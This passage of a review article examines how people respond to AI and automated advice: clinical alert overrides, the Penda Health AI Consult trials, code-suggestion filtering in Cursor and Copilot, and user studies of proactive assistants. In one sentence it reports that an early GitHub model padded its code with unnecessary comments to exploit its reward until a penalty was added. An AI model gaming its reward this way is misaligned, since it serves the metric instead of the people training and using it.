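The results fit overload better. Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit, on average. The number of patients they saw made no difference. If a clinician accepts 20% of reminders at three per visit, this trend implies 14% at four and about 10% at five. That is 0.60, 0.56 and 0.49 accepted reminders per visit, so adding reminders beyond three would reduce the total number accepted.

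If people become desensitised to a new reminder, acceptance should peak early and then decline. Only six new reminders had enough data to check this, and only one, for flu vaccination, followed the pattern. Its acceptance may have declined because patients who come in late in the season have often had the vaccine elsewhere. But Ancker and colleagues cite a study by Embi and Leonard (2012) in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Desensitisation may therefore depend on the kind of alert.

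The evidence for overload is weaker than the 30% figure suggests, because it comes from comparing different clinicians rather than the same clinicians with more and fewer alerts. Patients with several illnesses trigger more reminders, and a doctor with a complicated patient may have good reason to put off a cholesterol test. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for the number of illnesses, but they also found that clinicians who received more drug warnings accepted more reminders, which overload can't explain. They suspect an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many medicines each patient takes. A similar difference could account for some of the apparent overload.

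About a quarter of the reminders were repeats to the same clinician about the same patient within a year, and clinicians who received a larger share of repeats accepted fewer reminders. This could happen without fatigue, because when clinicians had refused a reminder the first time, they refused 88% of its repeats, perhaps for the same reason as before. Suppose a clinician accepts 20 of 100 reminders, each of the 80 refused reminders comes back once, and the clinician accepts 12% of those. The acceptance rate falls from 20% to about 16%, although the clinician is no more tired than before.

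By the same arithmetic, removing alerts that people always override raises their acceptance rate even if they pay no more attention to the rest. Ancker and colleagues cite a study by Simpao, Ahumada and colleagues (2014) in which a children's hospital stopped sending irrelevant drug alerts and pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. Their acceptance rate therefore doubled, from 7% to 14%. The hospital would have got the same result by removing half of the alerts if pharmacists had never accepted any of those. Removing them would still save time, but a higher acceptance rate is evidence of more attention to the remaining alerts only if the number of accepted alerts also rises.

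### Why clinicians override alerts

Overriding an alert can be a good decision. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those cases, they chose one of three reasons from a list: they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the patient's record or discuss the matter with the patient. Some wrote that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug, information the system evidently lacked. The chosen reasons don't show how many clinicians did what they said they would, since choosing a reason also dismissed the alert.

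Other overrides are responses to faulty alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that told doctors to verify a patient's home medicines, but went off if they opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. A doctor who overrides that alert isn't showing fatigue or making a mistake. Timing also matters, and hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) typically said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a record.

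The mix of patients can change the acceptance rate even if nobody's behaviour changes. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain common painkillers. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts for patients who had already taken this type of painkiller and 96% of the alerts for those who had not. At these rates, a clinic where 80% of such patients had taken the drugs before would have an acceptance rate of about 51%, compared with about 74% at a clinic where 40% had. Differences in patient mix may partly explain why emergency staff accepted 96% of the alerts while family and internal medicine doctors accepted 48%.

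Clinicians also accepted between 60% and 66% of these alerts each year from 2020 to 2024, while the number of alerts per year rose from 232 to 612. This is some evidence that acceptance need not decline over time when alerts are specific and fairly rare, although different clinicians may have received them in different years.

*Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (2026) reviewed 50 studies, but only four reported override rates for AI-based alerts, which ranged from 12% to 38%. Ancker and colleagues cite a range of 49% to 96% for conventional alerts. The lower rates might mean that AI-based alerts are more relevant, but four studies are too few to establish this, and the definition of an override varies between systems.

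### A language model that interrupts for serious concerns

The most detailed records of a language model advising clinicians come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, treat most of its patients. In 2024 Penda gave the officers a tool called AI Consult that commented on their notes when they pressed a button. They used it in about 60% of visits and often didn't act on correct advice.

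In January 2025 Penda replaced this with a version that runs in the background, which Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the notes at several points in a visit and returns one of three colours. Green means no concerns. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician may click or ignore. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes every decision.

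Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and were uncomfortable taking it back. The check now runs when the clinician moves on from an important part of the record. An early version displayed nothing when there were no concerns, and clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming, even though they knew how the tool worked. Adding a green tick solved this.

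From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covers nearly 40,000 visits. Independent doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Korom and colleagues report relative reductions in errors and the number of visits needed to avoid one, which together imply these approximate error rates from March onwards:

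| Kind of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The tool worked much less well at first. Penda tracked the share of visits that clinicians "left in red", meaning that the last check still found a serious concern. It could track this in both groups because the tool also ran invisibly for clinicians who didn't have it. Initially, both groups left 35–40% of visits in red. Penda then made the alerts faster and more reliable, had respected colleagues coach the clinicians, and sent each clinician their own rate and how it compared with their peers'. By the end, clinicians with the tool left 20% of visits in red, against 40% for the others. Clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors than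 the others in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% fewer afterwards.

Over 11 weeks, clinicians became more responsive to the alerts on average, the opposite of advice fatigue. But only the group with the tool got this coaching, so the study measured the combined effect of the tool and the coaching. The most responsive tenth of clinicians ended up leaving almost no visits in red, while the least responsive tenth got worse again towards the end.

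Clinicians may also have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the *first* check was red fell from 45% to 35% with the tool and stayed at 45–50% without it. Clinicians had not yet received any advice on the visit at that point, so Korom and colleagues see the fall as a gain in skill. It could also mean that clinicians learned to write notes that avoid red alerts from GPT-4o. For example, missing vital signs triggered a red alert, so entering them earlier would prevent one without any change in clinical judgment. Testing clinicians without the tool would help to distinguish between these explanations.

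The colours tracked errors in diagnosis but not in the choice of tests. Doctors found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits left in red, 35% of those left in yellow and 21% of those left in green. For the choice of tests, the figures were 29%, 33% and 31%, so a red alert gave clinicians no more reason than a green one to suspect a mistake.

Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. If the medians are a fair guide to the averages, clinicians spent about 48 extra minutes for each treatment error they avoided, and they also avoided some other errors in that time. The extra time may be well worth it, but in a crowded clinic it makes other patients wait longer.

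OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients' reports are also a poor measure of how good their treatment was. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones, perhaps because they had wanted the medicines.

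### The later trial

A randomised trial of AI Consult began four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and followed their patients for 14 days. This time nobody offered extra incentives to use the tool. The main outcome, treatment failure as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of 4,654 whose clinicians didn't.

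The mix of clinics differed between the two groups. For example, one clinic treated 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other group. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the tool could have prevented 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused one.

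This doesn't contradict the earlier fall in errors, because most errors in primary care don't lead to treatment failure within two weeks. If a treatment error doubled a patient's risk of failure, cutting the error rate from 57% to 49% would lower a failure rate of 2.0% to about 1.9%, or one fewer failure per 1,000 patients. The trial was much too small to detect that difference. It could also have missed rare but important successes. In *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a clinician named Njeri told WNYC that the tool had led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

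The trial offers the best evidence on how clinicians treated the red alerts. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of them and judged 92% to be at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The override rate was therefore 23%, or 80% if partial acceptance counts as an override.

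The panel thought that clinicians' response to the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases. Even if these included every case where clinicians ignored the advice, they must also include at least half of those where clinicians partly followed it. On this evidence, the main problem was under-reliance, as in the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues tabulated. However, the clinicians had seen the patients and might have had reasons they didn't write down.

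Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes. The odds that an expert would consider the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher, and the results for treatment plans were similar. But the trial found no clear difference in several specific decisions, including whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly for feverish patients and whether they diagnosed high blood pressure in adults who had it. Visits took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time in the earlier study may have come from the coaching or from early problems with the software.

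### Better notes or better care

In both Penda studies, experts judged the quality of decisions by reading notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judgments match those of a doctor who has seen the patient. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. They then read a language model's comments and could revise the plan. A doctor examined and treated the same patient independently, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The health workers' plans didn't affect the patients' treatment.

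The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%, and overwhelmingly found the comments helpful. University doctors who read the notes afterwards also preferred the revised plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in the plans, and the revisions were no closer to their own.

Laboratory tests provided a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The model's advice led health workers to skip some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for urinary infections and anaemia that came back negative. It did not significantly increase the share of patients with these conditions whom they detected.

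The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the doctor's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of all recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones. In the formula for the value of advice, *r* and *w* were nearly equal, as were the chances to gain and lose, so the benefit was close to zero whatever the acceptance rate.

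Part of the problem was missing information. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the doctor had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. The doctors' plans could also be wrong, so agreement with them is an imperfect standard. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that the Penda clinicians' care improved as much as their notes did. It doesn't show that AI Consult has no benefit, because AI Consult interrupts only for serious concerns, whereas the Nigerian system commented on every patient.

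### Overrides in a shop and a warehouse

Businesses can measure the effect of overrides more directly than clinics can, because they can compare profits or working time. Many firms let managers override automated recommendations in case the managers know something the system doesn't. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, tested this policy at a car parts retailer. Merchants overrode 71.24% of the recommendations, which reduced profitability by 5.77% on average but raised it for some products.

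A single average can therefore lead to the wrong policy. Suppose each product would earn the same profit without overrides, and overrides cut profits by 10% on three quarters of products and raise them by 7% on the rest. Total profits would then fall by 5.75%. Banning overrides would recover that loss, but allowing them only where they help would raise profits 1.75% above what the system achieves alone. The retailer could find those products only by measuring results for each type of product, because the override rate doesn't show whether a merchant has better information or is merely confident.

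Overriding was much rarer in the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where an algorithm tells packers which box to use and how to fill it so that as little space as possible is wasted. In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Sun and colleagues (2022) found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time. They concluded that packers did this sometimes because they had information that the algorithm lacked and found a better solution, and sometimes because the instructions were complicated to carry out.

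Alibaba then tried an algorithm that predicted which packages packers would probably move to a larger box, and changed the recommendation for those packages in advance. It randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. Sun and colleagues report that packers switched 29.5% of the targeted packages to a larger box under the old algorithm and 23.8% under the new one, and that average packing time for these packages was 4.5% lower under the new one.

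This is a real case of recommending the second-best action because people are more likely to follow it, like the health app that recommends a walk instead of a run. Packing time is also better evidence than acceptance, since recommending a larger box is bound to reduce switching. The gain applies only to the targeted packages, and about 70% of those would have gone into the original box under the old algorithm. A larger box for them would save no switching and might use more cardboard and van space.

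### Showing fewer code suggestions

Of the systems described here, code editors decide most often whether to give advice. Cursor, an editor with built-in AI, receives over 400 million requests a day for its Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer can press a key to accept the prediction or keep typing to ignore it.

A filter that predicts whether the user will accept a suggestion can reduce the number of unwanted ones shown. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes such a filter, which Parth Thakkar found in GitHub Copilot in 2022. The filter computed a score from 11 facts about the situation, including the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing.

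The filter that Mozannar and colleagues tested on Copilot's records works in two stages. The first stage predicts whether the programmer would accept a suggestion, using only the code and the programmer's recent behaviour. For example, someone who has rejected the last 30 suggestions will probably reject the next, whatever it contains. If this prediction is certain enough, the filter uses it to decide whether to show a suggestion, and Copilot doesn't have to generate one that the filter would hide. Otherwise, Copilot generates the suggestion and the second stage uses that too.

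A stricter filter raises the acceptance rate but also hides more suggestions that people would have used:

| Share of suggestions hidden | Acceptance rate for the rest | Accepted suggestions lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | None |
| 25% | 28% | 6% |
| 53% | 38% | 20% |

Mozannar and colleagues put the last acceptance rate at 45.6% but expect that to be too high. Their formula subtracts only some of the accepted suggestions that the filter would have hidden, and subtracting all of them gives 38%. All of these figures assume that people would have treated the remaining suggestions as they did before. GitHub has since built a minimal version of the filter into Copilot, but Mozannar and colleagues point out that only a study with users could show whether it makes programmers more productive.

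Cursor instead trained the model itself to stay silent. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will make a suggestion only above that threshold. This is the same as Horvitz's rule with a loss of 0.25 and a gain of 0.75. A designer who wanted a threshold of 40% could use rewards of 0.6 and −0.4. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether accepting it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

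During training, the model varies its behaviour somewhat at random, and the training method makes choices that earned a high reward more likely in future. The method needs data from the current model, because reactions to an older version don't show how people respond to the new one. For each training step, Cursor therefore releases an updated model to users and collects their reactions, which takes one and a half to two hours. Because of the random variation, the model sometimes shows a suggestion it would normally withhold. Otherwise, there would be no data to show that people had started to want such suggestions.

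The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, the number accepted barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the gain came almost entirely from removing suggestions that programmers would have rejected. This saved programmers' attention, but there is little sign of the effect that models of fatigue predict, in which people become more willing to accept the suggestions that remain.

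Acceptance is a better target for code completion than for medical advice, because a completion is useful when it saves a programmer from typing what they were going to write anyway. But this target doesn't favor better code that the programmer hasn't thought of and might reject. It also doesn't measure whether the code works.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues had found the same bias towards fragments. When they used an acceptance model to choose how much of a correct solution to show, the selected suggestion was just the first token (a word or part of a word) for at least 40 of 164 programming problems.

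GitHub now also counts how many characters programmers accept and keep, which excludes code they later delete. Its latest model scores 20% higher on this measure and has a 12% higher acceptance rate. When GitHub began rewarding more than acceptance in training, an early version favoured longer completions too strongly, and the model padded its code with unnecessary comments until GitHub added a penalty for them.

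## User studies of unsolicited help

Logs from code editors show which suggestions programmers reject, but not why. Even a useful suggestion may interrupt a thought, cover the code or make someone feel watched. To learn what bothers people, researchers give them an assistant that offers help without being asked, then watch them use it, collect ratings and interview them. Most of these studies involve 10 to 35 people for an hour or a week, so they are better at showing why help feels intrusive than how often it does.

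### Good help at a bad moment

*Oops, Not Now* (Li, Maram and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant called PEARL in a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming. Ten people with computer science degrees thought aloud while playing one level with PEARL and another with a display of other players' solutions, for 20 minutes each. By default, PEARL commented whenever a player added a new link to the board, with no minimum gap between comments.

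Four of the ten players criticised PEARL for interrupting them. One complained about getting feedback on every change "even though you haven't finished your updates". Players rarely objected to the content of the feedback, and several of the same people liked PEARL's explanations when they asked for them. At least five players minimised or abandoned the tool, although they could have turned off just the unrequested comments. On a 100-point scale, average frustration was 57 with PEARL and 43 with the display.

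Interruption probably doesn't explain all of this. Three players found the comments generic or repetitive, and one of them disliked hints of any kind. The display also differed from PEARL in much more than timing. And timing can affect quality, as when one player read a comment about a piece they had already removed.

Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, gave 16 employees of a large software company a text editor with AI "partners" for a week. The writers kept diaries and gave interviews afterwards. They set up the partners themselves, for instance one that suggests evidence when a claim lacks support. When a writer paused, finished a sentence or selected text, a language model checked whether any partner's condition applied. If so, a small tag appeared beside the text. The writer could click the tag to open a suggestion, or it would fade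 after 15 seconds.

The writers judged timing by whether a suggestion fitted what they were trying to do at that moment. A pause is a poor guide to this, because a writer may be stuck or may be working out the next sentence. They ignored most tags that followed a pause:

| What triggered the tag | Tags | Ignored | Opened only | Asked the AI to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 660 | 64% | 23% | 12% |
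| End of a sentence | 295 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Selecting text | 145 | 35% | 10% | 54% |
| All | 1,100 | 58% | 20% | 22% |

The writers ignored 58% of the tags but rated the help 7.9 out of 10 for timeliness and 8.1 for helpfulness. They said small, fading tags were easy to ignore. By the reasoning behind Horvitz's threshold, the tags were worthwhile if the average benefit of an opened tag was more than 1.4 times the average harm of an ignored one. Writers also liked suggestions phrased as questions, which left the decision to them, except when they didn't know enough to answer.

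The study had no comparison version, and the researchers paid participants to complete at least four writing sessions. People may also be more forgiving of interruptions they designed themselves.

### Programmers who got more done and liked it less

*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested a programming chatbot that made suggestions without being asked. Each suggestion began as a one-line summary that the programmer could expand. In a controlled experiment, programmers completed 12–18% more tasks with this assistant than with an ordinary chatbot. When the researchers made the suggestions more frequent, programmers were still more productive than with the ordinary chatbot, but the number who preferred the assistant to the ordinary chatbot fell by half.

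In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), 18 people each programmed with three versions of an assistant. The first mostly waited for requests. The second sent messages and edited the code on its own initiative, usually at boundaries between tasks. People understood its responses faster than the first version's, but it disrupted their work and they lost track of what it was doing. The third also acted on its own initiative, but showed its position with a moving cursor and could attach conversations to particular lines of code. It disrupted people significantly less than the second, which suggests that good timing isn't enough if people can't see what the assistant is doing.

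*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a longer study, followed 15 professional developers for five days in the editor they used for work. They engaged most with suggestions that appeared at natural breaks, such as just after a commit, when a programmer records a finished set of changes. They often dismissed suggestions that came mid-task. Timing may not fully explain this difference, because a suggestion after a commit can comment on finished code and so may be more useful. The developers' engagement held up over the five days, with no sign of advice fatigue.

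### Speaking first without taking control

In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) did not detect that people felt less in control when an assistant offered help unasked. Their assistant is for people who are bored with their social media feed but can't say what they would rather see. After about 20 posts, a button appears. Tapping it shows an observation about the feed, such as "75% of it is food and fashion", and a few options to click.

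In a laboratory experiment, 14 people used this assistant and 14 used a chatbot that waited for them to type. Average perceived control was 5.1 out of 7 with the assistant and 4.9 with the chatbot, but with groups this small, the margin of error includes a loss of control of about half a point with the assistant. People using the assistant also felt more strongly that they were actively exploring and influencing what they saw. Only half of the chatbot group opened the chatbot within five minutes, and four of the others later said they hadn't known what to say.

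People chose whether to tap the button, so the assistant's help was only partly unsolicited. Unlike the chatbot, the assistant also offered ready-made options, which may explain the benefits.

In an earlier study, nine of 12 people preferred an assistant that comments after several minutes of browsing to one that comments only on request and one that comments after every refresh. One person said the last "would feel like someone looking over my shoulder". But they had just tried the first kind and had only read descriptions of the other two.

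### Four design choices

These assistants differ in when they speak, how much attention they demand, how easy they are to dismiss, and whether they suggest something or do it. The studies often vary several of these choices together:

| Study | Moment | Attention demanded | How to dismiss it | Suggests or acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | After every new link | A new message | Minimise the tool or turn off comments | Suggests |
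| Zhang and colleagues | When the writer's own condition applies | A small tag at the side | Keep typing | Suggests, and edits on request |
| Chen, Zhu and colleagues | When recent activity suggests a good time | A one-line summary | Leave it unopened | Suggests, with a preview of the edit |
| Xie and Qi | After about 20 posts | A floating button | Keep scrolling | Suggests, then changes the feed once the person chooses |

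The game assistant and the writing partners differ in the first three choices, so comparing the two studies can't show whether players would have welcomed PEARL's comments if they had appeared as fading tags, or if there had been fewer of them. An experiment could vary each choice independently. Two options for each of the four choices would make 16 versions, but each participant could try several, and every participant's data would help estimate the effect of every choice.

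The best time to offer advice may be after the person has formed a view. *Interpretive Proactivity* (Wang and Kuang, 2026) cites a study by Kuang, Li and colleagues (2024) in which people looking for usability problems in videos strongly preferred to see the AI's suggestions after reaching their own interpretation. Waiting would also let researchers record the person's first judgment, which they need to measure acceptance.

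The choice between suggesting and acting changes the price of a mistake. Wang and Kuang point out that a person must notice and repair a wrong action, as when autocorrect replaces the right word. Suppose a correct edit saves a writer 10 seconds, a suggestion takes 1 second to read and accept or dismiss, and a wrong automatic edit takes 20 seconds to repair. If *p* is the probability that the edit is right, then

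- suggesting it saves 10*p* − 1 seconds on average
- making it automatically saves 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) seconds

Suggesting is worthwhile when *p* is above 10%. Acting is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 67%, but better than suggesting only when *p* is above 95%. An assistant that acts whenever acting would help on average will therefore act when *p* is between 67% and 95%, even though suggesting would be better. The threshold for acting should be higher still if the writer might overlook a wrong edit.

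### Learning what each person wants

People differ in how much unsolicited help they want, so some researchers have tried to learn the right amount for each person. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) used skin sensors and mouse movements to estimate when 32 people were struggling with general-knowledge questions. When the estimate passed a threshold, the system offered help. If the person accepted, they could select any part of the question for a language model to explain.

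The system adjusted its threshold after each question. It offered help less readily if the person had just refused it, and more readily if they had accepted it or had answered wrongly without it. Everyone also used a version that made the opposite adjustments and one that made random adjustments:

| Adjustments | Offers per 20 questions | Offers accepted | Average of people's acceptance rates | Share of all offers accepted | Right answers |
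|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 14.0 | 9.8 | 68% | 69% | 62% |
| Random | 11.2 | 6.8 | 44% | 61% | 55% |
| Opposite | 11.5 | 6.0 | 39% | 52% | 51% |

The researchers averaged people's acceptance rates, and on this measure the normal version beats the random one by about 23 percentage points. Dividing all accepted offers by all offers reduces the gap to about 9 points. The averages for the other two versions may be lower because some people received few or no offers in them and were counted as accepting none. Some of the remaining gap could arise because the normal version makes more offers to people who usually accept them.

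The experiment is weak evidence that the system found better moments to offer help. All three versions used the same sensors, so the experiment can't show that the sensors helped. People accepted three more explanations per 20 questions with the normal version than with the random one and got about 1.4 more answers right, so they may have done better because they received more help. The adjustments also depended on whether each answer was right, information that is seldom available in ordinary use.

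In interviews, 22 of the 32 participants said they valued getting offers of help without asking, while three wanted more control over when help appeared. Some had come to expect help and waited for it when it didn't come. This suggests that an assistant that often speaks first can change what people do when it is silent, an effect that most models of when to speak leave out.

*Sensing What Surveys Miss* also says earlier research found that timing explained 40% of the variation in whether people accepted help, and that people accepted identical suggestions three times as often at good moments. It attributes these figures to a two-week study of 18 people using ComPeer, a chatbot that offers emotional support. But the original study, *ComPeer* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), had 24 participants and lasted one week. It compared a chatbot that started conversations with one that waited for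 users to start them, so it didn't test identical messages at good and bad moments. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* also describes Pu and colleagues' experiment with 18 people as interviews with 24 developers. Given these errors, the figures it quotes from earlier studies are not safe to use.

In the ComPeer study, people felt more relieved over the week with the chatbot that started conversations. They were more satisfied with its messages about their own state and work than with those about its invented life.

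### Learning from simulated people

An assistant can annoy a new user before it has learned anything about them. To give it a starting point, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, had GPT-4.1 play 1,000 people going through a week of activities and reacting to an assistant's offers. They trained a small model on the results to learn five kinds of preference: when to speak, which subjects matter, how much control to leave the person, how to word a message, and how to adapt to the setting. The assistant then uses feedback to adjust to its actual user.

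The training raised the assistant's rate of matching the simulated user's preferences about when to speak or stay silent from 14% to 82%. But the result depended heavily on which model played the user. In a separate comparison, the trained assistant's decisions matched 88% of the time when GPT-4.1 played the user, 55% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40% with Llama 3.1. The assistant may have learned timing that suits GPT-4.1 rather than people.

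The researchers also showed 34 people pairs of responses to everyday situations, one from the personalised assistant and the other from an ordinary assistant. Participants preferred the personalised response 62% of the time. That response reflected a simulated person's preferences, not the participant's, so this is evidence that the responses were better in general rather than better suited to each participant. The same people then rated ten imagined interactions. Those whose assistant adapted to their ratings reported more trust and satisfaction than those whose assistant stayed the same, but the researchers treat this result as descriptive because each group had only about 11 people.

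The system counts an ignored suggestion as a sign that the person didn't want it. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this is only an approximation, since the person may have been distracted or busy. In the writing study, an assistant that learned this way could have begun to make suggestions less often after most of its tags, even though the writers were happy to have tags they could ignore.

### What annoyance predicts

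People's complaints about badly timed help match their behavior. Developers often dismissed mid-task suggestions, and writers ignored most tags that followed a pause. But someone who complains about timing won't necessarily reject the assistant. Four players complained about PEARL's interruptions, and two of them were among the four who thought it complemented the display.

People may refuse help even when it doesn't annoy them. In the general-knowledge study, 30 of 32 people said the help didn't disrupt them, but participants turned down or ignored nearly four in ten offers, often because they were already confident of their answer. An acceptance rate doesn't separate these harmless refusals from irritated ones.

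Annoyance may be a better guide to whether people switch an assistant off, because that decision depends on what they think of it as a whole. The programmers who received more frequent suggestions were less likely to prefer the assistant, even though it helped them. Mayer and Steyvers's experiment, described earlier, also suggests this, because frequent recent pop-ups predicted when people turned help off. But neither study tested whether people who said they were annoyed were more likely to switch the assistant off later.

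Short studies may miss most decisions to switch an assistant off. Suppose an assistant sends five badly timed messages a day, and each has a 0.5% chance of making the person switch it off for good. After five days, 88% of people would still be using it, and a study of 15 people would lose about two on average. After 60 days, only 22% would still be using it. To find out whether early annoyance predicts who switches the assistant off, researchers would need to ask people how annoyed they are in the first week and then record for several months who keeps it on.

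## Meta-analyses and alternatives to advice

A meta-analysis pools many experiments, so it can address whether people usually decide better with AI. A study of 15 or 30 people is too small for that, though it can show why help annoys them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have published two meta-analyses, and both found that people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. If that is typical, advice may often be the wrong way to combine a person and an AI, and researchers have begun to test other ways.

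### What the pooled experiments found

Experiments measure performance in different units, so the meta-analyses convert every result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = (mean score with AI − mean score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

with a small correction for experiments with few participants. The standard deviation measures how much scores vary within a group. If it is 10 points on some test, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points. The comparison is people alone for augmentation, and the better of people alone and the AI alone for complementarity.

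Vaccaro and colleagues covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Effects pooled | 370, from 106 experiments | 1,955, from 420 papers |
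| g against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| g against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. The −0.35 comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effects, because most experiments on generative AI had no AI-only condition. Those experiments can show that AI helped people, but not whether people with AI did better than the AI alone.

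In the 2024 analysis, the result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. People with AI beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when it was better (g = −0.54). This is partly due to how complementarity is defined, since any improvement counts when people are stronger, but people first have to make up the gap when the AI is stronger. Advice helped people more when the AI was stronger, with a g of 0.74 against people alone. Adding 0.74 and 0.54 suggests that the AI led by about 1.3 standard deviations, and that advice closed a little over half of this gap.

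Another reason, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, is that people who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI. This hypothesis would fit the earlier example in which people achieved complementarity on bird photographs but not on fake hotel reviews.

The comparison with the better party is also slightly unfair to people with AI. The standard is whichever party scores higher in the experiment, so luck tends to raise the standard when the two are close.

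### How far to trust the averages

In both meta-analyses, more than 90% of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. The averages are therefore of little use for predicting what would happen in a particular hospital. The 2026 analysis also includes writing and other joint work, where the AI does more than advise.

To explain the variation, the researchers looked for moderators, which are features that go with larger or smaller effects. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone when choosing between options (g = −0.27). They did slightly better than either alone when creating something (g = 0.19), though this could be due to chance. Explanations and confidence figures made no significant difference.

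The 2026 analysis found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave explanations, and better results on both measures when the person and the AI did different parts of the task. But it tested each feature separately and didn't correct for the number of tests. Experiments with explanations may also differ from the rest in many other ways. And explanations could raise performance just by getting people to agree with a stronger AI more often, as they largely did in the experiment on car prices. The result for divided work is more interesting because an adviser and the person it advises usually both do the whole task. In 2024, only three experiments had assigned separate parts in advance, which was too few to support a conclusion.

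AI agents did nearly all the work for *AutoAnalysis*. They screened 15,495 records, read the papers that seemed relevant and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, and had a model from a different company check further samples. The second model agreed with 90% of the agents' decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers. It found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. This is reassuring, but it is compatible with errors in up to a tenth of all papers, and two models can misread an experiment in the same way.

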